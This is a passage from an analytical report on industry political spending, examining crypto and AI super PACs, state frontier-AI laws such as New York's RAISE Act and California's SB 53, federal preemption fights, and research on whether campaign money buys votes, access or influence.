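But most people who lost money in the industry's worst failures weren't relying on a stablecoin issuer. Credit Slips' *The GENIUS Act* (2025), a post on a bankruptcy law blog, explains that most customers of FTX and the crypto firms Celsius, Voyager and BlockFi turned out to be unsecured creditors, who wait behind others for whatever is left. The courts also valued their coins as of the day of the bankruptcy filing, so customers whose coins later tripled in price could still claim only the old value. With some exceptions, the GENIUS Act makes companies that hold stablecoins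 for customers keep those coins separate from company money, but it wouldn't have covered an FTX customer's bitcoin.

The act also does not deal with most fraud. A swindler who persuades someone to send money can steal a fully backed stablecoin as easily as any other token. Americans reported $11.4 billion of crypto-related losses to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the internet crime losses it recorded, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that these losses rose 22% from 2024. There were 181,565 complaints, with an average loss of about $63,000.

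Victims also find it harder to recover crypto than other kinds of money. In a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, 65% of people who suffered fraud involving crypto lost money they never got back, compared with 31% for debit cards. The survey ran only three months after Trump signed the act, so it is a baseline for judging the law's effects later. The act requires issuers to be able to block and freeze transactions that break the law, which might in future stop thieves from cashing in some stolen stablecoins.

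Coinbase's poll also found that more than half of Americans would feel more protected if Congress passed the industry's next bill. People who wrongly feel protected may take bigger risks, which is similar to a concern raised on Credit Slips about stablecoins.

### The patchwork argument

The AI industry argues that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump similarly told agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that there would not be "50 discordant State ones" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC that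 state laws are "hurting innovation".

The usual evidence is that states introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025. But bills have no legal force until they become law, and most AI bills don't set rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, California was the only other state with a comparable law for these companies (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect on January 1, 2027.

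The two laws also differ much less than the word "patchwork" suggests, because New York rewrote its own to match California's.

| | New York, as first signed | New York, as amended | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | December 19, 2025 | March 27, 2026 | September 29, 2025 |
| In force | Amended first | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Companies with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same as New York's amended law |

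Hochul justified the changes by saying that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also lowered the penalties. Leading the Future, the industry's largest AI network, supported the final state law on frontier models once it resembled another law that companies had to comply with. The network still opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the original bill.

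### What the two laws require

New York's law covers anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training (more than 10^26 operations in the original version). Davis Polk, a law firm, describes two tiers of duties. Developers must file disclosures, report safety incidents and publish documents about how they manage risk. Large developers, those above a revenue threshold, must also write, publish and follow a framework for developing and deploying their models. The New York Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules and enforce them.

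California's law was the model for New York's, and Alston & Bird, another law firm, says New York's follows it closely. A company that has written a framework for California should therefore have done most of the work for New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the changes should ease some of the problems of complying in several states. This prediction is more credible because law firms earn money from clients who find compliance difficult.

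The revenue threshold limits the burden of compliance. If compliance cost a company $5 million a year in staff, lawyers and reporting systems, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties and 0.05% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Start-ups probably fall outside the main requirements, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

The patchwork argument is stronger in two other cases. New York's regulator could write rules that differ from California's. States also legislate on many uses of AI besides frontier models, so a small company that sells an AI product in thirty states could face thirty sets of rules even if its revenue is far below $500 million. A narrow preemption bill on AI products could help that company without changing the frontier laws.

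A single national rule isn't necessarily lighter than state rules, either. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither state's disclosure rules go that far.

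In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a broader case for restraint. He argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and hasty legislation. He says lawmakers know too little to write good rules for a technology that is still changing, so their rules go out of date and the biggest companies end up shaping them. He would rely on general laws against fraud and injury, with judges adapting them case by case.

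This argument draws on history and theory, and it doesn't measure what any AI law costs. It applies to a detailed federal AI statute as much as to a state one, so it does little to support replacing state rules with national ones. General law also doesn't always work well. FTX's customers had to rely on the ordinary bankruptcy code, which left most of them waiting with the other unsecured creditors.

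### What happened with self-driving cars

The car companies made the patchwork argument in 2017, when Strickland told Congress that inconsistent state rules on vehicle standards had "the potential to stifle this emerging industry". The coalition wanted a federal law confirming Washington's exclusive authority over how self-driving cars perform and leaving registration, traffic rules and insurance to the states.

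In 2026 the industry's trade association was still asking Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, but Waymo had already launched driverless services in four states. The prediction that separate state rules could stifle the industry was wrong, at least for the company with the best technology. The coalition's other founders had more trouble, but Ford and Lyft missed their deadlines in large part because the cars were hard to build.

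Strickland's testimony also suggests that federal rules were a bigger problem than differing state laws, which were only a potential obstacle. He called the federal limits on exemptions "a concrete obstacle", because the existing safety standards assumed a human driver.

The comparison with AI isn't exact. Waymo may have grown more slowly than it would have under one national law, but nobody can check. The federal government also kept its power to set vehicle safety standards, so car companies never faced fifty sets of design rules. A robotaxi company can enter one state at a time, while an AI company usually releases a model nationwide. If one state made an onerous demand, a robotaxi company could stay away, but an AI company might have to change its product everywhere.

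That last difference is the best argument for a national AI standard. But the argument depends on a state passing an onerous law, and New York moved in the opposite direction when it retreated to California's version.

### Would state rules help China?

State rules would give China the lead in AI only if they delayed American models enough to matter and burdened American companies more than Chinese ones.

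The New York and California laws seem unlikely to cause much delay. They require documents and incident reports, but don't limit the chips, electricity, data or researchers a company needs to train a better model. A large developer could lose time if its safety framework required it to hold back a model that had failed a safety test. But the company wrote the framework, so it presumably thought the delay would be worthwhile.

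Chinese companies aren't automatically exempt from the RAISE Act, which applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large Chinese developer that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers would have the same duties as an American one, although New York might struggle to enforce them against a company with no US office. The law still isn't perfectly even-handed, because it also covers American companies' models wherever they compete with Chinese ones abroad.

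States are more likely to slow American AI by restricting data centres than by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, because data-centre restrictions limit how much computing power companies can build. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in New York, supports a moratorium on data-centre construction. People mainly worried about China should care much more about that kind of rule, but the industry's case doesn't distinguish between the two.

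Public First also makes an argument about China, that export controls on chips would keep Chinese developers behind. The argument has some basis, since developers can't do without chips. But controls only work if officials can stop smuggling, and they give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips, so this claim also needs evidence.

### The safety side's claims

Brad Carson of Public First Action told CNBC that companies can't just release powerful models with no government concern, and that "everybody from the right to the left" recognises this. Opinion polls mostly support him. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of respondents, a large majority but not everybody, would keep safety rules even if development were slower. This is better evidence than Coinbase's poll because the question mentioned a drawback of having rules. People who favour rules in general may still disagree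 with the ones Carson wants.

Polls about AI rules, like polls about crypto, show what people want but not whether it decides their vote. The New York primary can't settle whether voters care enough about AI rules to vote on them, because Bores lost to a candidate who had co-sponsored the same safety law.

Public First also described the November results as a blow to the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts". This fairly describes what Leading the Future has done to particular legislators but oversimplifies its aims. CNBC found that both networks want some guardrails and overlap on subjects such as protecting children online. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers had weakened it, so it seems to support only rules that companies can easily live with, but it doesn't oppose all regulation.

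The main dispute is over preemption, specifically whether a federal law should be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", and pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal floor for privacy. Carson accepts preemption in return for a comprehensive federal law. Much of the argument is therefore about what federal rules should be offered in return for preemption.

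Opponents of preemption exaggerate too. Tech Times said in a headline that the June draft would freeze "state consumer protections", but its summary described a freeze on laws about AI development. These are different categories, though they could overlap depending on how the final bill defined development. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). If EPIC is right, warnings that the executive order will wipe out state protections are also exaggerated.

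Some researchers who favour regulation go further and suggest that their opponents are stalling. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands for more evidence before regulating AI resemble the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress writing about AI in 2024.

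The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't prove that the speakers had similar motives. By 1965 the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so asking for more evidence was unreasonable. Whether asking for more evidence about AI is unreasonable depends on the evidence that exists now. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants to wait until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. His firm would profit from the wait, but that doesn't make the question a bad one. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group.

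They have a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If companies hold most of the information about AI's risks, then lawmakers who wait for evidence before requiring disclosure are waiting for evidence that only disclosure would provide. This is a good reason to support laws like New York's and California's.

State AI safety laws mostly require companies to publish their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. A company could follow a weak plan perfectly, so these laws may not prevent a disaster. Public First Action wants safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and voters could easily conclude that a law with "safety" in its name provides them.

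The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's and have lighter duties. Lawmakers accepted this gap to spare smaller companies. That may be a reasonable trade, but it weakens any claim that the law prevents harm.

Both laws are too new to have a record. California's is less than a year old, and New York's hasn't taken effect. Even several years without a catastrophe would prove little, since one might not have happened anyway. Incident reports will be a better test, because they should show whether regulators learn about problems they would otherwise have missed.

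### Claims and verdicts

| Claim | Who makes it | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million Americans own crypto | National Cryptocurrency Association | Pew: 19% have ever used it. Federal Reserve: 9% bought or held it in 2025 | Almost certainly wrong |
| 52 million Americans own crypto | Coinbase, Stand With Crypto | The same surveys | Wrong as stated; about right for people who have ever used it |
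| Crypto owners are a unified voting bloc | Stand With Crypto | 7% of people who had traded crypto would let a candidate's position on it influence their vote | Unsupported; a small committed group exists |
| The GENIUS Act protects consumers | White House | Full reserves and priority in bankruptcy, but no insurance and a thin cushion | Partly true for stablecoin holders; little help against fraud or a failed exchange |
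| State AI laws are a crippling patchwork | AI investors, Republican leaders | New York amended its frontier law to match California's | Wrong for those two laws; plausible for small companies selling AI products in many states |
| State rules would stifle self-driving cars | The industry coalition in 2017 | Waymo launched in four states | Wrong as a prediction; a national law might still have helped |
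| State AI rules would hand China the lead | AI investors | The rules require disclosure and don't limit computing power | Unsupported for existing laws; more plausible for limits on data centres |
| Everybody wants AI rules | Public First Action | Gallup: 80% would keep safety rules even if they slowed development | Exaggerated, but a large majority does |
| The industry's super PACs oppose regulation | Public First | Leading the Future supported the weakened RAISE Act | Too simple |
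| Opponents who ask for more evidence are stalling | Some researchers who favour regulation | Similar wording to past industry campaigns | Unproven as a claim about motives |
| State safety laws would prevent AI disasters | Implied by supporters | Neither law has a record yet | Untested; better grounds to expect earlier warnings |

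## What the money changes among legislators

Crypto, AI and self-driving car companies all need votes in Congress or the state legislatures. Money could win those votes by replacing hostile legislators with friendly ones, scaring legislators who haven't been attacked yet, getting a company's people into meetings, or paying for the arguments that legislators end up repeating. Each would leave different evidence.

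| Route | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Replacing members | A seat changes hands because of the spending, and the new member votes differently from the old one |
| Deterring members | Members whom nobody attacked change position, especially those with the most to lose |
| Gaining access | Donors get meetings that otherwise similar people don't get |
| Supplying ideas | Legislators repeat a company's claims after hearing them from the company |

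Deterrence is the hardest effect to study because a successful threat requires no spending. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compare researchers who look only at money spent to police who conclude that guns don't matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

### Donations and votes

Most research on money in Congress asks whether members who receive more from an industry vote its way more often. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) surveyed nearly 40 such studies. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions from political action committees had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the effect donors wanted.

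They also ran their own test, using the scores the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting with business. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most two points on a 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared each member with the same member's record in other years, which removes the influence of lasting beliefs, the effect of contributions disappeared.

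That second step matters because interest groups mostly give to legislators who already agree with them. If a crypto company funds members who already like crypto, those members will vote for crypto bills, and the company will seem to have bought votes it already had. Conversely, a company that spends on doubtful members and ignores safe ones may seem to gain nothing, even when it wins over some of the doubters.

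The 2003 study is a poor guide to super PACs, though. The average committee gift then was $1,700, and all committees together spent only about $20 million on independent expenditures in the 2000 elections. In 2024, crypto's super PACs spent twice that on one Ohio Senate race.

One exception in the older research closely resembles crypto. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a House member's vote on a 1985 farm bill, and that the subsidy would have failed without the industry's money. On those estimates, about $192,000 in contributions protected more than $5 billion over five years. Few voters choose a candidate based on sugar policy, so a member could please the industry at little risk. Few choose one based on crypto either, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research poll that Rogelberg cites. Money probably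 has more influence on issues like these than on taxes or abortion, which voters and parties pay attention to.

Newer studies cover the years after *Citizens United*:

- Balles, Matter and Stutzer, in *Quid pro quo in independent campaign support by special interest groups?*, combined independent expenditures with House votes on more than 1,100 bills from 2005 to 2018. The spending was associated with how members voted, even after they allowed for each member's usual voting and constituents' preferences.
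- Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, matched members' votes with survey answers about the same bills. After the ruling, members agreed more often with the top three income groups (up 2.1 percentage points) and less often with the bottom three (down 4.2).
- Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, predicted votes with more than 90% accuracy and found that campaign money improved the predictions in both chambers.

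Donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, and Babenko and colleagues address this problem best. They studied what happened when very large donors died, since a death takes money away from a politician for reasons unrelated to any vote. The effect remained, and they call it "plausibly causal". But they measured a general tilt towards the wealthy, including through ordinary contributions, so the result doesn't show that a super PAC can buy a vote on a particular bill. The other two studies found associations, and a member may attract new money because their views changed.

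*The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2026) studies elections rather than legislators' votes, and its findings are the most discouraging for anyone hoping to replace members. Cox estimated a model on congressional races from 2010 to 2020 and found that super PAC spending by each side leads the other to spend more, so most of the effect cancels out. This describes the AI fight over Alex Bores in Manhattan fairly well. It describes crypto less well because there is no anti-crypto super PAC on Fairshake's scale, although parties can still respond in the biggest races, as they did in Ohio.

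### Who gets the meeting

The evidence on access is more direct, because Kalla and Broockman ran a randomised experiment on Congress. In the summer of 2013 a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet with about a dozen local CREDO members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All of the CREDO members had donated to political campaigns. The group described them as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

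Offices in both groups agreed to a meeting about half the time. But the representative or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases (8 of 64 offices) when the office knew the visitors were donors, compared with 2.4% (3 of 127) when it didn't. The numbers are small, though a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Mentioning donations in general was enough to produce this gap, since the emails never said that the visitors had given to that particular member.

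The experiment can't show whether access leads to votes. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom-of-information requests to US municipalities and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But cities are legally required to answer such requests, while a chief of staff can refuse any meeting.

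If a few words in an email can do this, someone who calls on behalf of a committee with $100 million in the bank will probably reach the member fairly quickly. AI companies also pay for access through lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One, a campaign finance group cited by Michigan Public. That is nearly two-thirds of what the AI super PACs spent on the whole 2026 congressional cycle, although these companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

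### Do companies get their money's worth?

Shareholders have a reason to estimate accurately what a friendly politician is worth, so Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked at share prices after very close elections, where luck largely decides which companies backed the winner. If donations buy favours, shares should rise at companies that backed a narrow winner but not at those that backed a narrow loser.

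In 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010, a win by a candidate the company had backed raised its share price by 0.05% on average, which is indistinguishable from zero (Kellogg Insight, *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?*, 2017). A second test, using betting odds on 119 Senate races, gave the same result. According to a summary written for the Cato Institute, the findings rule out an effect larger than 0.3% of a company's value.

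But 0.3% is a lot of money for a big company. For a crypto exchange worth $50 billion, it is $150 million, several times the $33 million that Coinbase had given Fairshake's network for 2026 by the end of March. The median company in the study also gave only $3,750 per election cycle, so the result shows that small donations don't buy large favours, but not what very large donations are worth.

Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar design on close special elections and found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% between companies that backed the winner and those that backed the loser. Special elections happen at odd times, so their effect is easier to separate from other political news. But close ones are rare, so a few unusual companies could drive the result, which makes the larger study a safer guide to ordinary corporate giving.

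### Crypto's bills

Crypto is the best test case because Congress has voted on crypto bills before and after Fairshake's first big election. FIT21, a 2024 bill, would have divided crypto regulation between the SEC and the commodities regulator, but the Senate never voted on it. The Clarity Act is its successor, and the GENIUS Act is the stablecoin law.

| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
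| FIT21, House, May 2024 | Passed, 279–136 | 71 |
| GENIUS Act, Senate, June 2025 | Passed, 68–30 | 18 |
| GENIUS Act, House, July 2025 | Passed, 308–122 | 102 |
| Clarity Act, House, July 2025 | Passed, 294–134 | 78 |
| Clarity Act, Senate vote to advance it, September 2026 | Failed, 49–50 (it needed 60) | 0 |

House Republicans voted almost unanimously on the two 2025 bills, so any effect of money on votes would be among Democrats. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed how House Democrats voted on both bills. For every $1,000 a member had received from crypto interests, the odds of voting for the GENIUS Act were 0.2% higher.

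An extra $100,000 in contributions would raise the odds of a yes vote by about 22%. House Democrats split 102 to 110 on the bill, so a typical member's chance of voting yes would rise from 48% to about 53%. The odds also rose by 7.4% with each percentage-point increase in the share of a district's households earning over $200,000, about as much as with $36,000 in contributions.

The study controls for ideology and finds that conservative Democrats were more likely to vote yes. This control doesn't rule out the possibility that donors gave to legislators who already agreed with them, because a liberal Democrat who already liked crypto would have attracted the money anyway. Ferguson also advises Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

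In the House, 78 Democrats voted for the Clarity Act, up from 71 for FIT21, an earlier bill of the same kind. Ferguson and colleagues describe the 78 votes as more than double the number expected, but the share of voting Democrats in favour rose only from about 35% to 37% after an election in which crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million. That small change could understate the shift, because by 2025 the bill was identified with President Trump, which gave Democrats an extra reason to oppose it. Still, most of the Democratic support for regulating crypto on the industry's terms existed before Fairshake had defeated any candidate in the November election.

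### Did fear move Democrats?

If members feared Fairshake, those with the most to lose should have changed their positions first. In May 2024 the Senate voted to overturn the SEC's policy on crypto accounting. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* lists and criticises the 11 members of the Democratic caucus who voted in favour.

Five Democratic senators faced hard re-election races that year. Three of them (Bob Casey, Jacky Rosen and Jon Tester) are on the list, compared with eight of the other 46 members of the caucus. Deterrence could explain the difference, and Fairshake had already said it would spend in Tester's state. A simpler possible explanation is that Democrats in competitive states vote with Republicans more often on everything. The list also leaves out Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake threatened most, but includes Chuck Schumer and Ron Wyden, who weren't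 up for re-election until 2028.

Ferguson and colleagues found that a House Democrat's margin of victory didn't help explain the 2025 votes. This is some evidence against deterrence, since members in close seats should have been more frightened. But Democrats in safe seats have to worry about primaries, where Fairshake's money has the most effect, and a November margin doesn't measure the risk of losing a primary.

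### What $60 million bought in the Senate

Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* reports that crypto's super PACs helped three senators the most: Bernie Moreno of Ohio, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. The groups spent $60 million on the three races, two-thirds of it on Moreno's. By contrast, FinTech Weekly's *CLARITY Act Campaign Finance* reports $265,500 in direct contributions to seven of the 46 senators on the two committees handling the Clarity Act.

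A company that tries to replace a member hopes for a successor like Moreno, who has done work on crypto legislation that Brown would not have done. He co-sponsored the GENIUS Act, and White notes that he used his seat on the Banking Committee to help write the Senate's draft of the Clarity Act.

Yet replacing Brown had a limited effect. If he had won in 2024, Republicans would still have had 52 seats, Tim Scott would still have become chairman of the Banking Committee, and the GENIUS Act, which needed 60 votes and got 68, would still have become law. Brown's defeat also made Elizabeth Warren, who is no friendlier to crypto, the committee's senior Democrat.

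Gallego and Slotkin are a better test of whether support creates loyalty, because Democrats are under pressure to vote the other way. Both voted for the GENIUS Act, and Gallego became the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for digital assets. But no Democrat voted to advance the Clarity Act on 15 September 2026, according to White's *Activity tagged "crypto lobby"*. A handful of Republicans also opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

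The $20 million of advertising in two close races didn't produce a single Democratic vote when the party wanted to block the bill. This fits the finding by Ansolabehere and colleagues that party matters far more than contributions. It doesn't prove the money was wasted, because a senator who opposes one draft can still help pass the next. The GENIUS Act also failed its first Senate vote, in May 2025, and passed a month later after changes.

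Republicans seem to have thought the industry owed them something. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reports that in May, after advancing the Clarity Act in committee, they were furious that Fairshake had $165 million but hadn't announced which races it would enter. These legislators clearly connected their work on the industry's bills with its money, which casts some doubt on the legal theory that uncoordinated spending buys no favours. Their complaint doesn't show that anyone sold a vote, though, and most of them would have supported the bill anyway.

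### Preempting state AI laws

The best-known congressional vote on AI took place before either of the two AI super PAC networks existed. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 to 214, a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Leading the Future, one of the two networks, launched the following month.

The 99 votes to remove the ban overstate how many senators opposed it. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn had collapsed and the ban was certain to lose. The 215 House votes for the bill also overstate support for the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

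The episode suggests that AI companies and their allies could get a policy into a bill but couldn't defend it once people noticed. Most large AI companies wanted relief from state laws, though Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued publicly against the ban. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, and senators listen to them.

Later attempts haven't done better. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill at the end of 2025 and gave up. Trump then issued his executive order, which can direct federal agencies but can't override state laws by itself. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 offered audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws. That month, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Michigan Public that Congress was still arguing over whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation.

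Leading the Future had by then raised more than $75 million, but Congress had passed neither the national standard the network wanted nor a strict federal law. Rogelberg points out that a slow Congress suits the network. The lack of legislation therefore doesn't show whether the money worked, since Congress is slow on most subjects even without such spending.

### Who weakened the RAISE Act?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes after the technology industry lobbied her, and legislators agreed to pass them the next year in return for her signature. The resulting March 2026 amendments brought the law close to California's. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

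Complaints about the bill came from both sides of the industry's political split. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the deal in December.

Leading the Future had named Alex Bores as its first target about a month before Hochul signed, and she was about to run for re-election, so the timing is consistent with deterrence. But governors were weakening AI bills before anyone threatened them with a super PAC. In 2024 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the first state bill to regulate the most advanced models, citing the risk to innovation. He signed a lighter law the next year, and Hochul then moved New York towards it. Ordinary lobbying and the wish to keep technology companies in the state explain these decisions reasonably well.

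The legislators who wrote and backed the bill don't look deterred. Bores campaigned on it, and Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored it, won the seat and promised to pursue much the same agenda.

### The self-driving bills

The car companies tried to change the law without threatening legislators' reelection. They had a trade association, a former regulator who spoke for it, and a safety argument that few legislators could check.

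This worked almost perfectly in the House, which passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017, so no member had to record a position. The bill would have stopped states from regulating how self-driving cars perform and raised the number of vehicles each manufacturer could exempt from existing safety standards from 2,500 a year to as many as 100,000.

The Senate's version, the AV START Act, cleared its committee that October and then stalled. Several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, held it up over safety, and trial lawyers wanted guarantees that injured people could sue. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to other legislation at the end of the year, and it expired when that Congress ended.

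A successor with the same name, introduced in the House in 2026, would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year and require companies to make a documented case that their cars are safe. Waymo can now show lawmakers crash data that nobody had in 2017, so the argument for this bill is stronger than it was for the earlier one.

A car industry super PAC probably would not have saved the 2017 bill. A few determined senators can block almost anything that isn't urgent, and Feinstein, who won re-election in California in 2018, was in no danger from an advertising campaign. The Clarity Act also failed in the Senate, despite backing from the richest super PAC network of any industry.

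### The ideas legislators repeat

Companies can also influence laws by shaping how legislators think about a technology before anyone drafts a bill. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values.

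The best example concerns AI's benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the second hearing Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating that caution.

Leach's other examples are weaker evidence that senators learned these ideas from companies. She quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Similarly, Senator Chris Coons was worrying about Chinese AI at the first hearing, but the executive she quotes warning about the Chinese model didn't appear until the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas elsewhere, perhaps from companies in private,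 or thought of a common metaphor and a common worry themselves.

Leach also writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. In the text, she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, so ten would be just under half. In her table, she labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who have pressed for tougher rules, as partly industry. Leach, a critic of AI, argues that the models can't learn or know anything, so she counts as industry myths some claims that many independent researchers accept.

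The hearings also didn't lead the subcommittee's leaders to favour light regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and his Republican counterpart, Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced AI, which goes further than either New York's law or California's. Altman had suggested licensing to them that May, so ideas for strict rules can come from companies too. Critics would say licensing was also in OpenAI's interest, since licences tend to keep out smaller rivals.

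For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. They asked how AI companies influence American policy. The experts' most common answers were:

- agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss (15 of 17)
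- advocacy (13)
- influence over academics (10)
- control of information (9)
- the status that comes with working in the industry (7)
- influence over the media (7)

These are informed opinions from a small group, and the interviews took place before AI had any super PACs. They show where specialists would look for influence, but not how often companies succeed. If the specialists are right, a company that helps decide which questions legislators ask at a hearing may gain more than one that pays for advertisements about immigration.

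### What legislators say about fear

Legislators have reason not to admit that a super PAC frightened them, and direct testimony is scarce. In a Public Citizen survey reported by Common Dreams (2011), one congressional staff member wrote that the prospect of a large donation to an outside group "has a chilling effect on our decision-making". The staff member was thinking of attacks from groups that hide their donors. This is one anonymous answer, collected by an organisation that opposes *Citizens United*, but it came only a year after the ruling and described the mechanism that crypto strategists later discussed openly.

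A member can rationally fear an attack that probably won't come. Suppose a House Democrat thinks that voting against a crypto bill would raise the chance of an attack in the next primary from 1% to 5%, and that an attack would cut the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The vote would then lower the member's chance of re-election by 0.8 points. That is a small loss, but if only 3% of voters call crypto their most important issue, the vote may win almost no support to offset it.

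The November elections changed how much harm legislators have reason to expect from an attack more than how likely an attack is. Fairshake still has the money to attack candidates, but members of the next Congress will have colleagues who survived its attacks, including Sherrod Brown. White lists three more Democrats who won in November after crypto super PACs spent against them in primaries: Juliana Stratton in Illinois ($10.3 million), La Shawn Ford in Illinois ($2.5 million) and Oliver Gilbert in Florida ($2.1 million). White concludes that the dominance lawmakers feared is now "significantly diminished".

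This is probably right for Democrats in general elections, where an attack funded by crypto billionaires may even help them. It is less clearly right for primaries. Crypto's side still won 9 of 14 competitive primaries and special elections, and the national trend doesn't protect an individual member from losing a primary. Republicans also have less reason to relax, since their voters haven't yet punished anyone in a primary for taking crypto money.

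AI's networks inspire less fear in legislators to begin with. White told Michigan Public that whichever side won the Manhattan primary would use the victory to threaten other candidates, but neither side's candidate won. Public First's spending in support of Bores also makes an attack look less frightening.

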